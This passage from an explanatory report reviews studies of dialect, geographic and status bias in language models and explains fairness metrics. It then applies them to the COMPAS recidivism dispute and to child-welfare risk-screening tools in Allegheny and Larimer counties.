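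"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested twelve versions of older language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious". The words it associated most with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". In invented trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1 per cent of those who did not.

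Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which developers had trained further on human feedback. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the words the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while those associated with dialect speakers rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. This is good evidence that a model's open statements can differ from its hidden associations, although the two models also differed in other ways.

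Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran a similar test on 19 newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about matched texts. On average, the share of texts that the models called professional was 77 percentage points lower for African American English, and the share they attributed to an educated speaker was 69 points lower. The shares for "intelligent" and "self-disciplined" were 18 and 15 points lower.

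The first two results are the most dramatic, but intelligence and self-discipline are clearer tests of bias because a person's grammar is no evidence of either trait. Sixteen of the 19 models rated dialect speakers lower on both. Professionalism is harder to interpret, since many people use "professional" to mean "written in standard English", which arguably makes the dialect relevant. Törnberg replies that the dialect has its own consistent grammar and that nothing in it justifies the penalty.

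Törnberg also tested changing only a person's first name. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points, but rated dialect speakers as less hireable, by an average of 31 points. Törnberg's explanation is that developers overcorrected when they trained the models against discrimination by name, which auditors often check. An agency that tested only names would conclude that the model favoured Black applicants.

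The link to poverty is weaker in these studies than in the medical ones. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Hispanic names as more likely to be poor, but the average gap was only 2 points and was statistically significant in one model. In a small test of 15 sentence pairs, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found that models often inferred a working-class background or little schooling from the dialect. But when asked how likely the speaker was to get into trouble, the models answered "unlikely" for nearly every sentence in both versions. A model can therefore infer that someone is poor without treating that person as a risk.

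Language models seem to show more dialect bias when they compare people side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets for twelve traits, first one at a time and then in pairs. They measured bias as the average gap in ratings between the two dialect versions of a tweet, divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. In DeepSeek-V3, this measure was 52 per cent larger on average when the model saw both versions together. An agency that ranks applicants or districts against each other should therefore test the model on rankings as well as single cases.

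### Rating places

Matched prompts can also vary the place. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and nearby landmarks of 2,000 inhabited places around the world. The models rated each place from 0.0 to 9.9 on measures such as its residents' average intelligence, morality and work ethic.

The researchers compared the ratings with infant survival, which is lower in poor places. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

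| Model | Intelligence | Work ethic | Morality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Pro | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, from probabilities | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

As a check, Manvi and colleagues also asked the models to rate places on things that hardly vary between them, such as residents' body temperature. The models agreed little on these, so the pattern for morality and work ethic is not just a side effect of asking for ratings.

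The last row is calculated from the probabilities GPT-4 Turbo assigned to possible ratings. Suppose a model gives the rating 5 a probability of 90 per cent for each of two towns, and the other 10 per cent goes to 6 for the first town and to 4 for the second. The model will usually print 5 for both, but the expected ratings are 5.1 and 4.9. GPT-4 Turbo's expected ratings of morality followed infant survival much more closely than its printed ratings did.

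A rank correlation takes no account of size, however, and some of these hidden differences were tiny. Manvi and colleagues therefore also calculated a bias score:

bias = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answered. A model can score low by giving every place similar ratings or by refusing to answer. The average score was 0.54 for Gemini Pro but only 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2. For work ethic, Gemini Pro scored 0.63 with a correlation of 0.65, so its ratings must have differed from their mean by about a point or more on average (0.63 ÷ 0.65 = 0.97).

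All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and the study compared places across the world, not districts within one city. An agency could use the same prompts for its own districts, replacing infant survival with a local measure of poverty.

### When a model favours people of low status

In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) found the opposite of what we would expect from a model that treats poverty as a pathology. In October 2025 they asked a GPT-5 chat model to make 30,618 choices between two patients competing for a scarce service, such as an early clinic appointment or a rehabilitation grant. They told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit.

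The model tended to choose the patient with lower status. After correction for presentation order, it would choose a high-status professional over an otherwise identical service worker 30.5 per cent of the time, and a major donor over a non-donor 32 per cent of the time. A dishevelled patient had nearly twice the odds of being chosen as one in casual clothes. The researchers had considered beforehand that training against discrimination might produce this result.

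In all seven scenarios that Gandhi and Balas tested, the chosen patient got help, so their results do not show that newer models are safe for poor people. A model that associates poverty with need will favour poor people when it allocates help, but the same association could raise a poor family's score when the model assesses whether children are at risk. Cost records had a similar double effect in the hospital and insurance examples.

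Studies of how models explain failure come closer to testing whether they treat poverty as a personal defect. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) tested whether models attribute success and failure to a person's effort and ability or to outside causes such as luck. It reports that marginalised groups got less credit for success and more blame for failure. The detailed results are less clear, since the models mostly gave outside causes for both Black and white men. The test also compared groups by race and gender, so it would need to be repeated with rich and poor people.

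### Whether instructions or further training help

Telling a model to be fair has had mixed results. Omar and colleagues challenged GPT-4o on 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental-health assessment only for the labelled patient, and it withdrew 24 of the recommendations. This is encouraging, but chatbots often back down when challenged. The figure would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often GPT-4o withdrew sound recommendations when challenged.

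Gandhi and Balas's model made its uneven choices even though it was told that the patients were clinically identical. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested ten models with the sentence "common stereotypes about social groups are false" placed before each item, and the bias scores changed by less than 0.003. That test measured which continuation of a sentence the model assigned a higher probability, so an instruction might have more effect on a written decision.

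Kondapally and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions' scores narrowed for half of the twelve traits, including laziness, but widened for others, such as intelligence. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight, including laziness. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better than the training, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

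Switching to another company's model may not help either. *StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models from ten providers and found that a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. It attributes this overlap to a structural cause rather than a fault of one developer. But the bias scores for places differed sixfold between models, so an agency should compare the candidates on its own task.

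### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have recently built language models that could show more directly what models learn from older writing. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and case law, and a "modern twin" with the same design trained on recent web pages. A tester could give both models pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they say "labourer" or "pauper", then compare how much the word "pauper" changes each model's predictions.

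Nobody appears to have published such a test for poverty. Levine and colleagues measured their model's general ability and knowledge of later events. They warn only that the model reflects the values of its sources and can produce offensive text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) likewise tested their model's language skills and its knowledge of events after its cutoff.

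*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models on Polish text from before 1918 and examined their prejudice against Jews rather than the poor. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for communal office. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model produced a birth notice. The first result shows that a model can learn a judgement of unfitness from period text alone. But the prompt named the topic, and one sample cannot show how often the judgement would appear without such a cue.

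Not every difference between talkie and its twin would come from attitudes, because scanning errors make the old text harder to learn from and its subjects differ from those of the web. Some later material also got through the filter, so talkie knows about Roosevelt's New Deal. The version without chat training is the better one to test, because talkie's makers used modern Claude models to judge the chat version's answers.

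Old text also over-represents people whose writing was kept in libraries. Nearly 98 per cent of Luo and colleagues' training text comes from books in Harvard's library. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a model trained on old text as an extension of "what was written and preserved", not of what people in 1930 believed. This matters less for tracing old ideas about poverty, since the tester wants to measure the influence of the officials and scholars who wrote about paupers.

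### Use by agencies

None of these studies examines a language model that an agency already uses to score poor families or districts. The closest is *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026), which grew out of work with a nonprofit that helps people living on the street. Before exploring how the nonprofit might use a language model, the researchers used its case notes to test how well Llama models predict who will be placed in housing. They compared the results across demographic groups and with those of a random forest.

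The nonprofit's notes had most names and exact locations removed. That helps, but a client's quoted words can still reveal dialect, and a mention of a shelter or a benefit office can reveal poverty. A tester can alter those details in a sample of notes and check whether the predictions change.

The agency should test the exact model and prompt that staff will use, and repeat the test whenever either changes. Gandhi and Balas accessed their model under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which a provider can point to a newer model without the user changing anything.

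## Testing a finished model for bias

Matched prompts show whether one detail changes a model's answer, but not whether the answer is right. To test that, an assessor can score people whose outcomes are on record and compare the results across groups. Assessors usually check calibration first, then error rates. A third test compares the scores with an outcome that the scoring agency does not produce, such as hospital injuries. This takes more work, but it can reveal label bias that the first two tests miss.

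### What calibration and error rates measure

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. When an agency turns the score into a yes-or-no flag, assessors often check a simpler figure, the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal PPVs "predictive parity" and points out that a calibrated score can fail this check. Suppose the agency flags everyone who scores above 50 per cent. If the flagged people all score 60 per cent in one group and 90 per cent in another, the PPVs will also be 60 and 90 per cent, though every score is correct.

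Error rates group people by outcome instead of by score. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. Parents who have done nothing wrong will care most about the FPR.

Both checks assume the labels are correct. A health model could therefore be calibrated on cost while overlooking sick patients, and a model of two unequally watched districts could match its skewed records perfectly. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that researchers often admit their labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

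Equal error rates are no safer as evidence that a model is fair. Suppose an agency has records on 1,000 richer and 1,000 poorer families, with serious neglect in 100 of each. The records of the richer families are correct, but caseworkers have mistaken poverty for neglect in another 100 of the poorer ones. In both groups, a model flags 60 per cent of the recorded cases, real or mistaken, and 10 per cent of all other families. Its error rates are therefore equal when measured against the records, but it wrongly flags 140 of the 900 poorer families without serious neglect, compared with 90 of the 900 richer ones.

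| | Richer, by the records | Poorer, by the records | Richer, in fact | Poorer, in fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15.6% |
| PPV | 40% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The model wrongly flags 140 poorer families and only 90 richer ones, although the error rates calculated from the records are equal. The PPVs calculated from the records are even more misleading, because they are higher for poorer families, for whom a flag is actually less reliable. An assessor who relied on these PPVs would conclude that the model was too harsh on richer families.

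Even random errors in the labels can distort the tests more for one group than another. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) describes experiments that flipped some labels. On average, the same rate of flipping changed the calibration error 1.5 times as much for the minority group as for the majority.

### Why the two tests conflict

Even with perfect labels, a model usually can't pass both tests if the groups have different base rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the N(1 − p) people without the outcome gives Chouldechova's identity:

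FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here is the result for two groups with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 250 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 100/750 = 13.3% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same share of cases in each. But the model is three times as likely to flag someone without the outcome if they are in group A.

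A builder who lowers group A's false positive rate to 13.3 per cent must also change its PPV or FNR. If the PPV stays at 60 per cent, the model must miss 80 per cent of group A's cases instead of 40 per cent. If the FNR stays at 40 per cent, the PPV in group A rises to 82 per cent, so a flag is more likely to be correct in group A than in the other group. All three rates can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal, the model makes no false positives, or it finds no true cases, which would make it useless.

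Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for whole scores at about the same time. When two groups have different base rates, a calibrated score can't have the same average in both groups among people with the outcome and also the same average in both groups among people without it, unless its predictions are perfect.

### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), opened with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who, with a friend, had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had shoplifted $86 worth of tools and had earlier convictions for armed robbery,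 scored 3. Two years later Prater was in prison for another theft and Borden had no new charges.

Two cases prove little, but the journalists also had scores and arrest records for thousands of people in Broward County. The table uses counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

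| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both races. Other critics of the investigation showed that the score was calibrated.

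Both sides' figures were roughly right. If white defendants had had the same PPV and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27 per cent by the identity, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants. So the difference in base rates alone would have produced a large gap.

Chouldechova's paper argues that the gap in false positive rates does harm, although some people took this to mean that it was a harmless by-product of arithmetic. If a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average extra penalty for Black defendants who don't reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the gap. With a penalty of 12 months and a gap of 21 points, they serve about two and a half extra months on average. In a programme where a flag brings help, people who need it but aren't flagged lose out.

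ProPublica also mishandled its data by requiring two years of follow-up for people without a new arrest but not for people with one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this raised the overall base rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake changes the PPVs but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

A more serious problem is that nobody in this dispute had data on reoffending, only on arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If police catch Black reoffenders more often than white ones, the recorded difference in base rates is larger than the real one.

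Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how much this could matter. They assumed that police arrested every Black defendant who reoffended, made no false arrests, and missed some white reoffenders. If the missed reoffenders made up 12 per cent of white defendants, the two groups would have equal true reoffending rates. In that case, the paper's formulas, applied to ProPublica's counts, put the true false positive rate for white defendants between 5 and 29 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below the 45 per cent for Black defendants, so the score's false positive rates would still be unequal if both groups reoffended at the same rate.

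It would probably damage Northpointe's defence too. The PPV for white defendants would lie between 59 and 94 per cent, depending on how many of the missed reoffenders had high scores. If it were near the top of that range, a flag would be much less reliable for Black defendants than for white ones. The arrest records can't show where in the range it falls.

The choice of label could reduce the uncertainty. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing has little effect on arrests for violent crime, but stronger evidence that it affects drug arrests. A test that counts only violent rearrests is therefore easier to trust, although it includes fewer cases.

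### Holding other traits equal

Another approach compares Black defendants with similar people of other races. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) reported that COMPAS scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher for Black defendants than for other people with the same recorded traits. The range comes from several methods. One gives more weight to people whose traits are rare in their group, another matches each Black defendant with a similar person and discards anyone left unmatched, and a third uses a version of the random forest to make comparisons within small groups of similar people.

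COMPAS does not use race as an input, and the same inputs always produce the same score. If the researchers had held every input equal, the gap would be exactly zero. The gap they describe as the causal effect of race must therefore come from inputs they did not hold equal.

Suppose a score rises by one point for every two past arrests, and Black defendants have, on average, two more past arrests than white defendants of the same age. A study that controls only for age will find a gap of one point, and a study that also controls for arrests will find none. Neither result settles whether the score is biased, because the first study overstates the bias if the extra arrests reflect more offending, and the second misses it if they reflect closer policing.

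The choice of controls therefore matters. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, but their published list of variables includes neither past arrests nor income. It does include the recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the score, so controlling for it could hide part of the gap. ProPublica's analysis controlled for the number of prior offences, age, sex, the charge and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

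The size of the gap that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report, 0.124 to 0.190, is also hard to interpret. If these figures are points on the ten-point scale, the gap is only 3 to 5 per cent of the average score of 3.6. If they are differences in the chance of a high score, the gap is 12 to 19 percentage points. In one passage the article instead describes them as a gap in reoffending rates. The data also contain 60,789 records split evenly between three COMPAS scales, so most people probably appear three times, which would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

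Researchers also dispute whether race can be a cause in this sense. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, doubt that anyone can say precisely what it would mean to change a person's race and leave everything else the same. Poverty raises the same problem, because a poor child who had been born rich would also have had a different school, address and medical record. It is easier to ask which input produces a gap and whether that input measures danger or past treatment.

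### Whether to force the rates to be equal

If a model's error rates differ between groups, a builder can set a different threshold for each group until the rates match. Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues argued in 2017 that doing this with COMPAS would reduce public safety. Goel, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues later argued that such rules can also harm the groups they are meant to protect.

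The main example is screening for diabetes, using survey data on 18,000 American adults. Earlier research suggested that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5 per cent. A clinic that followed this rule would miss 1.7 per cent of white patients with diabetes but less than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients with diabetes. To equalise the two rates at 0.7 per cent, it could lower the threshold for white patients to 0.9 per cent and raise it for Asian patients to 2.5 per cent. It would then deny a useful test to an Asian patient with a 2 per cent risk and give a white patient with a 1 per cent risk a test that isn't worth the trouble.

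The false negative rates differ because risk is distributed differently in the two groups. Fewer Asian patients have a risk close to the threshold, so fewer of those with diabetes fall just below it. The original rule already treated people with the same risk alike. In child welfare, making the rates equal could similarly mean ignoring poor children in real danger or investigating richer families with little reason.

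This is a strong argument when the scores are accurate. In the diabetes example, the label comes from health interviews and laboratory tests, which don't depend on how closely officials watch each group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that arrests are different. If arrest data exaggerate the risk of Black defendants, a model that predicts arrests less accurately might predict crime as well or better. They say a fairness rule doesn't reduce safety as long as it corrects the scores by no more than the bias in the arrests.

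The logic is right, but their own experiment supports it poorly. They adjusted a model until it rated nearly equal shares of Black and other defendants as low risk. Its accuracy for Black defendants fell from 76 to 53 per cent. If "positive" means low risk, as it does in the article's conclusion, the adjusted model rated 607 of 621 Black defendants and 614 of 623 others as low risk, so it reached near-equal shares by flagging almost nobody. Arrest data would have to be almost worthless to justify that correction. A second version, which aimed for equal error rates, did much better. Its accuracy fell from 74 to 69 per cent for Black defendants and rose slightly for others.

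*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) supports the reply mathematically. It proves that a fairness rule can sometimes make a firm better off when the firm's labels wrongly mark some qualified people in one group as unqualified. For instance, a rule that accepts a tenth of each group will still do so when the labels understate one group's qualifications. But the paper also finds that in some of the cases where the firm gains, the selection no longer meets the chosen standard of fairness.

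Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that builders can almost always find several equally accurate models, some with smaller gaps between groups. Looking for a model with smaller gaps is sensible before setting separate thresholds. But to decide whether a further correction is justified, the builder needs evidence from outside the agency of how biased the label is.

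### Comparing a child-welfare score with hospital injuries

Allegheny County's screening tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which depends partly on the agency's own staff. Its builders had already compared the second version's scores with hospital visits. In 2020 Vaithianathan and colleagues published a larger comparison in a medical journal. They linked the scores of 47,305 children, reported to the county between April 2010 and May 2016, to the records of Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They compared the highest-scoring 5 per cent of children with the lowest-scoring half.

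| Reason for hospital visit | Highest-scoring 5%, per 100 children | Lowest-scoring half, per 100 children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The researchers again used cancer as a check, and this time they found no association with the score. CSDA's *Study in JAMA Pediatrics confirms the value of predictive risk modelling* (2020), an announcement from Vaithianathan's research centre in Auckland, says the study settles a long debate about using removal as a proxy for harm.

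It does settle part of the debate, because children with high scores would be unlikely to have three times as many injuries if the score reflected only the agency's habits. But 98 of every 100 children in the top 5 per cent had no recorded visit for an abuse injury. The lowest-scoring half accounts for roughly as many abuse injuries as the top 5 per cent, about 50 each, because it contains ten times as many children.

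The comparison also leaves out the 45 per cent of children in between. The tool's high-risk protocol covers the top 15 per cent, so most of the children near its threshold are in that group. Many neglected children also never have an injury that needs hospital treatment.

A score can predict injuries well overall and still be too high for poor families. If poverty added three points to every poor child's score, the children with the highest scores could still have the most injuries. To detect this, an assessor has to compare injury rates for poorer and richer children with the same score. The published rates don't include that comparison.

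The injury data do offer a clue about racial bias. CSDA reports that the tool is particularly sensitive to the risk facing white children, and says that the county may be under-protecting them. If white children are injured more often than Black children with the same score, then white children's scores are too low relative to Black children's or, equally, Black children's scores are too high. The injury data can't show which description is better, so they can't show whether the county should investigate more white families or fewer Black ones.

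Hospital records have their own biases, because doctors who look harder for abuse in some groups of children will also find more of it there. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment* (Salimi-Jazi, Liang and colleagues, 2024) examined national data representing 634,309 injured children in hospital. Doctors were more likely to suspect abuse if the child was Black, even after the researchers controlled for socioeconomic factors and the type of hospital. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that the odds were 75 per cent higher than for white children. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of children with fractures, in which Black and Latino children were eight times as likely as white children to have a full set of X-rays to look for abuse, regardless of insurance or how likely it was that abuse had caused the injury.

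Injuries from any cause are a better check than injuries attributed to abuse, because a broken arm goes into the records whether or not a doctor suspects the parents. Deaths depend even less on opinion, and *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein) included them in a test of a New Zealand model on children born in 2011. But deaths are rare, and an injury enters the data only if the family goes to a hospital in the study. Poorer families may rely on an emergency room for injuries that richer families take to a private doctor.

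An assessor can reduce that problem by counting only injuries serious enough that any family would go to hospital, such as broken legs and severe burns. The assessor then groups children by score and compares injury rates for families with and without Medicaid. If poorer children who score 18 have such injuries only as often as richer children who score 15, the score probably overstates the danger in poorer families by about three points.

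## What staff do with scores, and how their decisions become new data

Even if a score exaggerates the danger in poor families, an agency might still treat them more fairly with it than without it. Staff who decide without a score can be biased too, and staff who see one can overrule it. To find out whether a score makes decisions fairer, researchers have to compare the decisions staff make with it to those made without it.

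### Allegheny County before and after its tool

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, made this comparison for Allegheny County's screening tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that staff were free to dismiss. They had scores from a later version of the tool for reports going back to 2013, so they could compare families with similar scores before and after the county introduced the tool.

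Before they had the tool, staff investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports that scored 18 to 20, the gap fell from about 9.2 points to 3.2, after adjustment for the allegation, the type of caller and the children's ages. Most of these reports fall under the high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default. Before that default existed, staff dismissed reports about high-scoring white families more often than reports about high-scoring Black families.

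The researchers' evidence suggests that the tool brought more high-risk white families into investigations, so the narrower gap does not mean that the county left more Black families alone. Some of those white families were presumably poor, but the study did not compare families by income, so it can't show whether poor families as a whole were better or worse off.

In its 2024 review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the gap among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 per cent. That figure comes from an earlier version of the same study, and the drop in the published version is smaller. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county. An evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, which the county commissioned, eases the concern that their involvement affected the main result. According to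 the county's review, the evaluation found that the overall gap in investigations shrank by 32 per cent, close to the 31 per cent in the published study.

In a before-and-after comparison, the effect of some other change can look like the effect of the tool. Rittenhouse and her co-authors could partly check for this in removals from home, because state law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse whatever their score. Relative to those reports, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half, though the result was only weakly significant. The racial gap in investigations widened again over the following years, except among the highest-scoring reports, where it stayed narrower.

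To check whether staff had narrowed the gap by missing more children in danger, the researchers counted the reports that staff dismissed but that were followed by a removal within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent of reports about white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent of reports about Black children. This is encouraging, but the check relies on removal, which is also the label that the tool predicts, so it would miss any harm that never leads to a removal.

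### How the tool can narrow a gap that it would widen by itself

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that if the county had simply followed the tool's scores, the racial gap would have been far wider than the one the staff's decisions produced.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
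| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Rittenhouse and her co-authors call this exercise purely theoretical, because the county never intended to decide by the tool's score alone. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the tool, since the rule in the last row would have investigated about 59 per cent of these children and staff investigated only 47 per cent. But the ratio between the two groups is also higher under the rule, which would have investigated Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times for staff using the tool.

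An invented example shows how both studies can be right, though they may seem to contradict each other. Suppose staff receive reports on 100 families from each of two groups, and the tool gives a high score to 60 families in group A and 40 in group B. Before the tool arrives, staff investigate 70 per cent of A's high-scoring families, 50 per cent of B's, and 30 per cent of the low-scoring families in both groups. Afterwards, they investigate 70 per cent of B's high-scoring families too, and the other rates stay the same.

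| Who decides | Group A investigated | Group B investigated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff before the tool | 42 + 12 = 54 | 20 + 18 = 38 | 16 |
| Staff with the tool | 42 + 12 = 54 | 28 + 18 = 46 | 8 |
| The tool alone | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The tool halves the gap because staff now treat equal scores equally. The remaining 8 points come entirely from the scores. That gap may be justified if group A's families are in more danger. But if the scores are too high for group A, staff still investigate too many of its families, even though they treat equal scores equally.

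In Allegheny, at least part of the remaining gap seems unjustified. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports about Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, measured by whether a child left at home would be removed within six months. Staff investigated the reports about Black children 9 to 10 percentage points more often before the tool was introduced and 6 to 7 points more often afterwards. Stapleton and colleagues checked predictions against outcomes and found a racial gap in accuracy of 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 for staff using it. Both tests rely on the child-welfare system's own records of later outcomes, so neither can rule out bias in those records.

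Stapleton and colleagues also show that correcting the data can reverse such comparisons. In their first analysis, the tool alone predicted outcomes better than staff did, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent. After the county sent them a corrected dataset, staff did slightly better than the tool, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. The racial gaps hardly changed, but the researchers no longer draw any conclusion about whether the tool or staff are more accurate.

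Staff can reduce the gap by discounting old records that the tool counts. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Staff can also notice errors in the scores. According to the county's review, a software fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores in its first year. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Staff could see the families' records, so they could often tell when a score looked wrong. They would find it much harder to spot a score that was wrong because the records were wrong.

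### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on the effect of showing staff a score comes from a trial in a Colorado county, which Allegheny's review identifies as Larimer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned 4,681 reported children, by household, either to a group whose scores staff could see or to a control group. Teams of about five people decided which families to investigate. The score used past records, but not the current allegation, to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years.

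In the months that followed, children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). They also did better on an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046). There was no such benefit for children whose scores staff should have seen but couldn't because the system was temporarily unavailable, which is a useful check on these results.

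Teams with scores chose different families to investigate, but did not investigate more families overall or more high-scoring ones. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent in the control group. The teams also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave teams a quick summary of the family's past, leaving them more time to think about the present. If so, a score can improve decisions even when it doesn't lead staff to investigate more high-scoring families.

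The results on race are promising but uncertain, because only 170 of the children were Black. In the control group, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children. That gap largely disappeared when teams had the score. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the true effect could be much smaller. The gaps in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to narrow by half or more, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a software command. Allegheny's review, written before the correction, still cites a 56 per cent reduction in the racial gap in injuries.

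This trial also provides rare evidence about income. Grimon and Mills ranked the control group by score and marked the top 30 per cent, the same share that staff investigated. A county that followed this ranking would have investigated significantly more children from families on food stamps, and more Hispanic children, than staff did by themselves. Under the researchers' assumptions, the extra investigations would not have prevented more harm in those groups than staff with the tool did. Staff judgement therefore spared some poor families investigations that would have had little benefit.

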